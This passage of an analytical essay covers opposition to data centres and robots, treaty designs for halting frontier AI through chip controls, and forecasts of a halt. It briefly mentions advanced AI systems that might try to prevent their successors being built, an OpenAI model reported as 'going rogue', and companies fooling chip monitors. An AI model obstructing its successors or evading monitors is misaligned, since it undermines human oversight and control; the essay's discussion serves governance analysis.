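Builders then started 4.6 GW in October, the second-highest monthly total on record. A reader pointed out that three huge buildings accounted for more than a third of this, and that the third-quarter drop would have been only 14% if they had started a month earlier. So the slowdown may be mostly due to timing. American builders now have 58 GW under construction, almost as much as the 65 GW already operating, and they started twice as much in the past 12 months as in the 12 months before.

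These figures show that opposition had not shrunk the boom by the autumn of 2026. They don't yet reflect the November elections, because the new governors haven't taken office. A fall in construction starts during 2027, concentrated in the nine states with pauses, would be the first good sign that opponents are reducing the total. If starts rose by the same amount elsewhere, the projects would only have moved.

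### Hyundai and the robot called Atlas

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's parent group announced plans to put Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics, on car production lines. The company's South Korean union responded by demanding a veto rather than a permanent ban, saying it would reject robots on the lines "without an agreement with workers".

Wage talks at Hyundai Motor began on 6 May. Union members voted to strike, stoppages began in July, and on 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in a decade. Workers struck for 60 hours, which stopped the lines for 120 hours because the factories run two shifts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal* cites an industry estimate of 55,200 lost vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in lost sales. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*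 (Lee, 2026) gives the company's own, lower estimate of more than 1 trillion won.

Hyundai said the strikes were about pay. Lee names robots as one of the main issues that held up a deal, but the union also wanted a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit, and record bonuses at South Korea's chip makers had raised expectations. Nobody can separate the two causes precisely, but the settlement suggests that pay mattered more:

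- Monthly base pay rises by 100,000 won, about $73.
- Each worker gets a bonus of 400% of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won, along with 15 company shares.
- Hyundai will hire 500 new production and technical workers, 200 of them in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028.
- If South Korea raises its retirement age, the company will follow without extending the pay cuts it gives workers near retirement.
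- Hyundai drops ten compensation claims against the union.
- The two sides will share information about new technologies and respond jointly to the changes they bring.

Only the last of these is directly about robots, and it doesn't give the union the veto it had demanded. During the talks, the union agreed that the company needs robots to stay competitive. The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026) reports that the two sides will hold further talks about employment when new businesses begin. Union members approved the deal with 61.55% of the vote on a turnout of 78.6%, so slightly under half of all members voted for it.

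The dispute probably didn't delay Atlas. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the robots will go first to Hyundai's plant in the US state of Georgia, from 2028. The South Korean union doesn't represent workers there. Hyundai chose Georgia before the strikes, so they can't have caused the decision, though the company may have expected labor trouble in South Korea.

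The strikes could even speed up automation in the long run. The union values the package at 40.84 million won (nearly $30,000) per member this year, or about 1.6 trillion won for its 39,638 members. Much of this is a one-time bonus, but the more a company pays its workers and the more production it loses to strikes, the more it gains by replacing them with machines.

### Cranes that need a person

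American dockworkers have won much stronger terms. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents them on the East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024. Employers soon offered a 62% pay rise over six years, but the two sides took until January 2025 to agree on automation.

Their contract, which runs until 30 September 2030, continues an existing ban on fully automated equipment, meaning machines that work without any human involvement. Employers may install semi-automated cranes but must add union jobs when they do, which reduces the money the cranes save.

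Container terminals in other countries have long used the forbidden technology. Rotterdam opened a terminal with driverless vehicles in 1993, so the East Coast will be 37 years behind when the contract expires. The union is responsible for only part of that gap. Automated terminals are expensive to build and don't always move containers faster than people do, so some ports wouldn't have wanted one anyway.

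Dockworkers on the West Coast have a different union, which has mostly accepted new technology in return for money, whereas the East Coast has a cap on it. In 1960 the West Coast union let employers bring in new machinery for about $5 million a year towards early retirement and guaranteed wages. In 2008 it accepted automated terminals, and Los Angeles and Long Beach now have several.

### Driverless cars and trucks

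San Francisco is the best-known case of a city losing a fleet of driverless cars, although the city had no power to remove them. California state agencies issue the permits, and in August 2023 they let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services over city officials' objections.

That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about six metres. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Within days Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and they never carried paying passengers again.

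Waymo kept its permits, and in June 2024, eight months after the suspension, it opened its San Francisco service to everyone. The suspension helped end one company but barely delayed driverless taxis in the city, because Waymo was already operating there.

New York has delayed robotaxis. State law requires a person at the wheel, and when New York City let Waymo start testing in August 2025, it allowed up to eight cars, each with a specialist in the driver's seat. In February 2026 Governor Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxi services outside the city because it lacked support in the legislature. By then Waymo had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix for more than five years.

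California's permit rules kept driverless heavy trucks off the state's roads but did not stop Aurora, a company that makes them, from developing them elsewhere. California left heavy trucks out of its driverless permits for years and only proposed to include them in April 2025. Texas had meanwhile barred its cities from regulating driverless vehicles at all, and Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston that spring. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, not any government.

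### Blocking one country's robots

Some restrictions target a supplier instead of a technology. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department banned Chinese automated-driving software from new passenger cars, starting with the 2027 model year. The rule shuts Chinese robotaxi companies out of the American market, but the American company Waymo still offers robotaxi rides there, and the Chinese companies have expanded in the Gulf states.

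In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, a market that the Chinese company DJI dominates. Owners could keep flying the drones they had, and shops could keep selling models it had already approved, so the rule takes effect gradually.

Humanoid robots could be restricted next. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imported robots threaten national security, and such investigations can lead to tariffs. A bipartisan Senate bill would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese robots. Supporters of such measures want more American robots.

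A ban on Chinese robots may leave the United States with fewer robots for a while, because Chinese robots are cheap. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, has sold a small humanoid for about $16,000. Chinese parts matter even more than finished robots. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's humanoid would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. If that is right, a ban that covered parts would nearly triple the cost of parts for an American robot until new suppliers appeared.

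### What resistance costs the industry

Voters, unions and cities have stopped many projects and at least one company, but they have not yet stopped a technology. Whether they slow one down depends on how much of the work they stop is done elsewhere instead.

A rough calculation gives the scale for data centres. Construction starts in the United States have been doubling every year. If that continued, and opponents permanently removed a fixed share *x* of each year's starts, the industry would reach any given rate of building later by:

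delay in years = log₂(1 / (1 − *x*))

| Share of new capacity lost for good | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 2 months |
| 25% | 5 months |
| 41%, the share in states with pauses | 9 months |

These delays are calculated as if no lost project moves to another state or country, which overstates them. Slower growth would lengthen them. At 25% growth a year, losing a tenth of new capacity would cause a delay of nearly six months. Either way, AI capability should be delayed less than construction, because developers also get more out of the chips they have.

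Developers have plenty of other places to go. Candidates who wanted moratoriums lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama. Google announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysia that same week, though Cleanview calls the timing a coincidence. But moving takes time and money, and the best sites already have power lines, water and fibre-optic cables. As more towns refuse, the remaining ones can demand more of developers.

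Limits on new data centres should therefore affect prices before they affect supply. National Law Review reports early signs that finished data centres and fully approved sites are gaining value, since the limits protect them from competition and may let their owners charge higher rents. Higher rents would hurt small AI developers, which rent most of their computing power, more than companies that already own large sites, so a campaign against big technology companies could strengthen some of those companies.

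Resistance to robots is likely to last longest where the work can't move, such as in docks, city streets and hospitals. A port in New Jersey, for example, can't unload its ships in Rotterdam. Resistance is harder to sustain in factories, because a union that makes automation too expensive in one plant gives the company a reason to build the next one somewhere else. Hyundai, for instance, can build cars in Georgia.

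## Could a worldwide halt be agreed and enforced?

A worldwide halt would have to start with the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not restrain anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

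### When does it pay to stop?

Whether a country should halt depends on what it wants most and what it expects its rival to do. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the value of an outcome to the United States first and to China second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| United States | China | If winning alone is best | If a joint halt is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
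| Halts | Races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Races | Halts | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the United States and China each see winning the AI race alone as the best outcome, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. For example, if China halts, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by halting. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by halting. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although a joint halt would have given them 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's rejection of a slowdown suggests that he sees AI this way.

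A government that fears losing control of its own AI may prefer a joint halt to any other outcome. It would halt if it were sure its rival would too, but race if it expected the rival to race. Suppose it values a joint halt at 4, racing while the rival halts at 3, both racing at 1, and halting alone at 0. If it thinks the rival will halt with probability *p*, halting is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so halting is better only if *p* is above 50%.

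Verification makes it much easier to reach that point. Suppose inspectors catch a secret race 90% of the time, early enough for the honest country to resume racing, so that both get 1. Cheating on a country that halts is then worth 1.2 instead of 3, and the honest country can expect 0.9 instead of 0. Halting is then the better choice if *p* is above about 3%.

Verification can hold a deal together even when each government would most like to win alone. With the numbers in the table, cheating leaves a government worse off than complying once inspectors catch more than a third of cheats. Three Berkeley professors argue similarly in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that a country may gain less from cheating than it loses later when the agreement collapses. This deterrent works only if the rival discovers the cheating before the cheat has a decisive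 lead.

AI companies face the same problem. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a system that would let developers and governments pause together, but warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) also reports that earlier that year the company had weakened its 2023 promise to halt dangerous work, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

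### Why treaties target chips

AI development needs researchers, ideas, data and chips, and chips are the easiest of these to control. Ideas and data can cross a border in seconds, but advanced chips are physical objects whose supply chain depends on a few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, using lithography machines supplied only by ASML, and those machines need mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Inspectors would therefore have few factories to watch.

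Controls on chips also work best before a dangerous model exists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once somebody has trained the model, governments have to worry about far smaller groups of chips.

### The draft agreement

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. Their draft, from November 2025, would work like this:

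1. The United States and China lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country.
2. The coalition bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
3. Governments find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory.
4. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep it in a monitored data centre. Inspectors check that the chips there are running existing models or doing permitted training.
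5. Governments ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade the limits. They check compliance partly by interviewing researchers.
6. Countries that refuse to join or break the rules face export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, coalition members may disrupt their projects.

The training limit is strict. The largest known run, for Grok 4, was about 500 times the limit, and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, was about four times the limit. But people could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it, so they suggest starting with measures that build trust.

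The 16-chip limit fits the training ban well, because 16 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to do 10²⁴ operations. But they would do 10²² in under three weeks, so the rule requiring approval for medium-sized runs would depend partly on people obeying it.

### How a fixed cap wears out

A cap on training compute allows more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the cap can produce a model that would originally have needed 27 times the compute.

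Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain that range from threefold to 60-fold. The choice matters a great deal:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of the 10²⁴ cap after three years, at today's efficiency | Time until a run at the cap matches one of 5 × 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁷ | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 years |

Governments could lower the cap to compensate, but they would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips too. At a threefold yearly gain, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to one chip after about two and a half years. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to need monitoring. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this, and think it would be wrong to try.

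This is why the draft restricts research, the part its designers like least. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain to 20%, the limit wouldn't reach a single chip for about 15 years. Having less computing power would also slow research, since many discoveries about training come from large numbers of experiments. But a single breakthrough could undo years of restraint. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two ordinary years of progress.

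Scher and colleagues want to stop research that they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do, few enough to interview. Interviews would be of little use if AI did the research, which is one reason MIRI wants a halt before that happens.

### Finding the hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides enforcement into supervising known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, who wrote it, expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. The search also starts with incomplete records, as Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them.

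A site with 10,000 H100s could break MIRI's cap in about three days, but it would be much less useful for getting ahead of today's best models. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian says OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A tenth as many of the same chips would take three to five years. A strict cap is therefore much easier to break than one near the frontier, but a country also gains much less by slightly exceeding it.

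### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its own proposal in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. Both countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. The group estimates that they could find 98.5%.
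2. They move the chips to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop.
3. From the early 2030s, they let companies train better models up to a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They keep it in secure data centres and use it to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.
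5. They allow superintelligence only once they have good evidence that it will be safe, which in the scenario happens in 2040.

Plan A is mostly a cap that rises over time, with a pause near the top of the human range. The group doesn't want it to last for many decades because arms control treaties often collapse, training gets cheaper, and either country might be using its hidden chips to build a military AI. The group calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

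The plan requires an unusually capable American government. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats the United States as if the president could decide everything. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, and the courts could reject parts of the plan. The agreement would therefore probably take longer to set up than in the scenario, though a frightened Congress could remove some of the obstacles.

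A more worrying criticism, from Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that Plan A could make an intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement later collapsed. Under the plan, the world holds back software but keeps building chips, so its computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without this growth could take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

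Plan A would deter cheating by giving each country the power to shut down the other's AI. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily destroy them. The chips would also stop working without regular permission from the rival. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return, which would wreck China's economy without necessarily helping it catch up.

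In the payoff model, detection therefore deters cheating only if the rival responds in time. If inspectors catch 90% of cheats but the rival responds in time to only a third of those, just 30% of cheats meet a timely response, and cheating is again the better choice for a government that most wants to win.

Forethought would start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips already making money. Secret projects would benefit more under this approach, because better software is easier to steal than a data centre. On balance, Forethought's order seems safer, because a government unsure which approach is right should begin with the one it can reverse.

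A halt might also happen without a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a world in which countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This would need less cooperation than a treaty, but each country would have to see what its rivals were doing and remain able to disrupt it. One attack could also lead to war.

### Are governments running out of time?

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He gives four groups of causes:

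- **Lost control of chips.** Smuggling, secret stockpiles and sales to many small buyers could leave too many chips untracked, or companies could learn to fool the monitors.
- **Weaker training limits.** Algorithms could become too efficient, or developers could learn to spread a large training run over many small sites.
- **Dangerous models.** Once somebody has trained one, a government can't prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. The best open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.
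- **Politics.** Economies could come to depend on ever better AI, companies could lobby against limits, or the United States and China could go to war.

Governments could reverse some of these changes. For example, a state that refuses inspections today might accept them after a disaster, and the superpowers did accept inspections in nuclear arms treaties. But Barnett rates algorithmic progress and the creation or release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He recommends measures that would cost relatively little now, including keeping track of chips, building location checks into new ones and keeping chip production concentrated.

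Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, which makes the argument hard to test. It would sound equally urgent whether they were one year away or ten. The measures he proposes are still worth considering, because they would also help governments that only wanted a slowdown.

One of his points of no return may already be close. He counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a directly harmful one. If the 1.7-fold speed-up that METR attributes to AI at Anthropic counts as substantial help, a halt would have to restrict how AI companies use existing models as well as what they train.

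### Chips that can't train

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks a different kind of chip could solve part of this problem. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), he describes a "hardwired" pause that he and 26 other researchers designed.

Factories would switch from making chips that can train AI to making "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. A country that stole or smuggled these chips still couldn't use them to build a better model.

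Chips with one model built into their circuits already exist, but few companies want them because a better model soon replaces the built-in one. A pause would make these chips more attractive. The designers think the pause could last ten years or more, with older chips gradually going out of use.

Krueger writes that governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. That would leave at most about 20,000 hidden worldwide, compared with about 300,000 under Plan A's estimate. Neither figure comes from an actual search. The plan also depends on the United States and China both wanting to pause. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, another of its designers, told Nautilus that political willingness may be the hardest part.

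### The case against a long halt

Opponents of an indefinite pause argue that it would get harder to enforce every year. As training became cheaper, governments would have to watch more people and suppress research that scientists now publish freely. Any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, which offer a much smaller reward, so these critics think a long pause would need something like a world government with police-state powers.

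Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that Plan A's rules resemble those for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Plan A's rules would apply to chips that cost around $40,000 and are not found in laptops. Training one frontier model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. He accepts that the rules would have real drawbacks, including a ban on training new models with openly available weights.

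The two sides are partly talking about pauses of different lengths. Alexander's reply is convincing for a pause of about ten years, while training still needs special chips, but not for one lasting many decades. He concedes that stopping technical progress entirely could require measures that seem authoritarian. The objection applies more strongly to MIRI's proposal, which might need to last many decades.

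A pause could also last longer than needed. If governments demand proof that advanced AI is safe and nobody knows how to provide it, they may keep extending the pause. People would then die of diseases that better AI could have helped to cure. Semafor argues that today's AI could drive years of innovation even if frontier development stopped, which would reduce this harm but not eliminate it.

Rivalry with China is a further objection. Forethought calculates that Plan A would cut America's computing power advantage over China from ten to one to less than two to one, and would make new algorithms public. If the agreement collapsed, China would be much better placed to win. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. Someone who considers a takeover very unlikely would reasonably conclude the opposite.

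The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* casts doubt on whether any treaty would hold, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is a decent record for slowing the spread of a weapon over more than half a century, but it would be inadequate for a halt on superintelligence, which a single successful defector could end.

### Would a halt reach robots?

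Most of these designs would affect robots only through their software. Robots use motors, gears, batteries and cameras that many factories also make for other products, so inspectors would have no single supplier like ASML to watch. MIRI's draft doesn't limit these parts or the finished machines, and its exception for self-driving cars would probably cover many robots that do one kind of job. Robot makers could also keep using existing general-purpose models, but they would lose the improved models they now expect to build on.

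The hardwired pause could restrict robot makers more, because it removes chips that can train AI of any kind. A company teaching its robots a new chore would have to use the remaining older chips or a supervised research site, which the pause's designers suggest allowing for declared and transparent research. The robots' onboard chips might also need approval for each new model, depending on how broadly governments applied the rule.

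Plan A goes furthest. According to Forethought, it confines robots and chip factories to special economic zones, where the rival country could destroy them if the agreement failed. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote that also mentions negotiated limits on robot production. These rules are meant for a future in which AI has made robots so productive that they could quickly build new chip factories. But a country that wanted to hide robot production could make the parts in plants that also make parts for cars and washing machines.

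## How likely is a deliberate block?

Most AI forecasts leave out deliberate intervention, but *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, assigns probabilities to it as well as to technical obstacles. Allyn-Feuer was developing AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They estimated the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, which they defined as companies having widely deployed AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

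### Ten steps to 0.4%

Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps succeed.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| AI doing one person's work costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
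| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI systems don't themselves cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Removing all risk of regulation would raise the estimate only to about 0.6%, because the five technical steps have already cut the probability to about 1%. Social and political trouble is still a substantial factor, since the last five steps together leave just a 38% chance of avoiding derailment.

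"Derailment" is also much weaker than a block, since it means any delay that pushes transformative AGI past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if AGI arrived by then, it would probably be in the five years before the deadline, when even a short delay could make it late. Their 30% for regulation is therefore mostly the probability of a slowdown. They call the figure a guess, and support it with past cases such as nuclear power and human cloning and their expectation that governments will act once jobs and national security are visibly at risk.

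The 10% for delay caused by AI covers the possibility, which Chalmers also raised, that advanced systems might advise against building their successors or try to prevent it.

### Is the chain too long?

Christiano objected that the estimate treats factors that can make up for one another as separate requirements. Suppose a result depends on the sum of five independent factors, each equally likely to be above or below average. All five will be above average only about 3% of the time, but the sum will be above average half the time. Similarly, better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. Christiano also thought a war would make AGI harder to build by 2043 but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

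Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their probabilities were conditional and that they had averaged over a wide range of possible computing needs. Their 30% figure for war already allowed for wars that wouldn't push AGI past the deadline. They multiplied a 40% chance of a severe war by a 75% chance that such a war would cause that delay.

That answers the point about war, but not the broader objection. The chance of derailment depends heavily on when the technology would otherwise arrive. A four-year halt in chip production caused by war would push AI due in 2041 past the deadline, but not AI due in 2030. The two conceded that derailment would be much harder if AGI could come early. So anyone who becomes more optimistic about the technical steps should also raise the probabilities of the later steps.

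### What has happened to the technical steps?

Later evidence has weakened the cost estimate most. It starts from a guess that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. Matching that would take roughly 100,000 to a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, yet frontier models that solve open problems in mathematics need only a few chips to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for an error of a factor of 10,000 in either direction. But they expected hardware to improve by at most a factor of 100 within 15 years, whereas the cost of a given AI capability has been falling about 13-fold a year, mostly because of better software. Nobody can settle the question of cost yet, because no AI can do nearly all jobs at any price.

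They also underestimated private investment. They thought 100 gigawatts of new power plants could easily cost $1 trillion, "far beyond any private investment ever made". Investment in AI chips and data centres is now approaching $1 trillion a year.

The learning step looks more likely than it did in 2023, at least for software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that many skills would require years of real-world practice, one attempt after another. A robot with enough general training can now learn some simple packing jobs from about an hour of robot data. That result doesn't show that AI can quickly learn to run a company or nurse a patient. The 60% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for cheap, good robots still seems reasonable.

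Deliberate intervention matters more as the technology becomes more likely to work. If the five technical probabilities were 90%, 80%, 60%, 60% and 70% (invented numbers), together they would give 18%, and the unchanged social steps would reduce that to about 7%. Removing regulation would raise the total to nearly 10%, a gain of three percentage points, compared with less than a fifth of a point under the original probabilities.

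### A yearly chance of a halt

A simpler model leaves out the technology and uses a hazard rate, the chance that a binding halt begins in a given year if none has begun before. If the rate is a constant *h*, the chance of a halt within *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

| Yearly chance | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 33% |
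| 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% |

For comparison, a 30% chance over twenty years, the figure that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for regulation, works out at about 1.8% a year.

Fast progress leaves less time for a halt. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows the work. He concludes that in many futures only aggressive pacing or a pause within 6–12 months could avoid a catastrophe. If the chance of a halt is 5% a year, the chance of one beginning within that period would be at most 5%.

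But alarming progress could also raise the yearly chance of a block. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 after detecting dangerous capabilities. None did. In 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, OpenAI interrupted training, and the US government forced two models off the market. These actions all fell far short of a binding halt, but they suggest that the yearly chance isn't constant.

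The yearly chance of a halt would have to rise to 29% for three years to carry the same overall chance as twenty years at 5%. American politics makes a yearly chance that high hard to believe before 2029. WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) notes that Trump remains president until 20 January 2029 and that most contested bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump could veto a law to halt AI. He could also order a halt much faster than Congress could pass one, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed, but he has rejected even a slowdown.

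A halt must also last to count as a block. If a halt has a 20% chance of ending each year, it has about a 51% chance of lasting three years. A 14% chance that a halt begins therefore means about a 7% chance of a halt that lasts three years. Allowing for countries that refuse to join would lower this estimate further.

### How a disaster would change the odds

The yearly chance of a deliberate block probably depends mostly on whether something goes badly wrong. Forecasters and AI experts at a workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute thought that a "moderate" AI catastrophe would raise the chance of US limits on training compute by 2025 from 10% to 30% (Aldred, 2023, *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*).

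The workshop defined a moderate catastrophe very broadly, as any disaster that led a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. By that definition, one may already have happened. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reported in July 2026 that Trump had floated further controls after an incident at OpenAI. No limit on compute followed. Jurkovic thinks lobbying Washington for a pause becomes promising only after an incident about ten times as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face.

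A made-up example shows how much a disaster could matter. Suppose the chance of a sufficiently bad disaster is 10% each year, and the chance of a halt is 2% in an ordinary year and 30% in a disaster year. The overall yearly chance of a halt is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, and disaster years account for more than half of it.

Multiplying each country's probability of halting can understate the chance that they all halt, because one disaster could frighten several governments at once. Suppose the United States and China each have a 20% chance of halting. If the decisions were independent, both would halt 4% of the time. But suppose there is a 25% chance of a disaster that frightens both governments, and each independently has a 65% chance of halting if it happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Each country's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that both halt rises to about 11%.

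Not every disaster would make a deliberate block more likely. A war over Taiwan could unintentionally slow AI severely by cutting off the supply of chips, but it could also make an agreement between the United States and China almost impossible.

Estimates of how likely a bad enough disaster is vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who thought a catastrophe involving AI had a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. If only events that rare could cause a halt, they would add at most two percentage points to the chance of a halt by 2050. But Semafor describes a survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe before 2030. That survey's definition of a catastrophe included $100 billion in losses, which a large cyberattack could cause without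 killing anyone. Losses on that scale might persuade a government to impose a halt.

### What forecasters have said about pauses and treaties

Volunteers on Metaculus and bettors on prediction markets have forecast deliberate interventions directly. The markets include Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which uses play money; Polymarket's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027*; and a contract on the exchange Kalshi, whose rules appear in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*.

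| Date of forecast | Event | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The US restricts compute capacity by 2027 | 15% | Aldred |
| May 2023 | The US and China sign a treaty requiring mutual transparency about large training runs by 2030 | 16% | Aldred |
| May 2023 | Three of the largest labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Aldred |
| August 2025 | The US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2035 | 25% | Metaculus |
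| March 2026 | An international moratorium on frontier AGI development, with serious enforcement, by the end of 2033 | 23% | Manifold |
| May 2026 | A moratorium on new AI data centres becomes law anywhere in the US by the end of 2026 | 93% | Polymarket |
| June 2026 | The US and China agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | 9% | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | The US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030 | 5% | Metaculus |
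| June 2026 | The US restricts compute capacity before 2050 | 40% | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses any AI research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027 | 13% | Solflare |

Under the hazard formula, the international forecasts all imply yearly chances of roughly 1.5% to 4%, though they look inconsistent before conversion. The forecast for US compute restrictions by 2050 implies about 2% a year, which is close to the figure from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders and below the 5% in the worked example. This agreement is only moderately reassuring, because the questions cover different events, only five or six people on average answered each workshop question, and the Manifold market has few traders.

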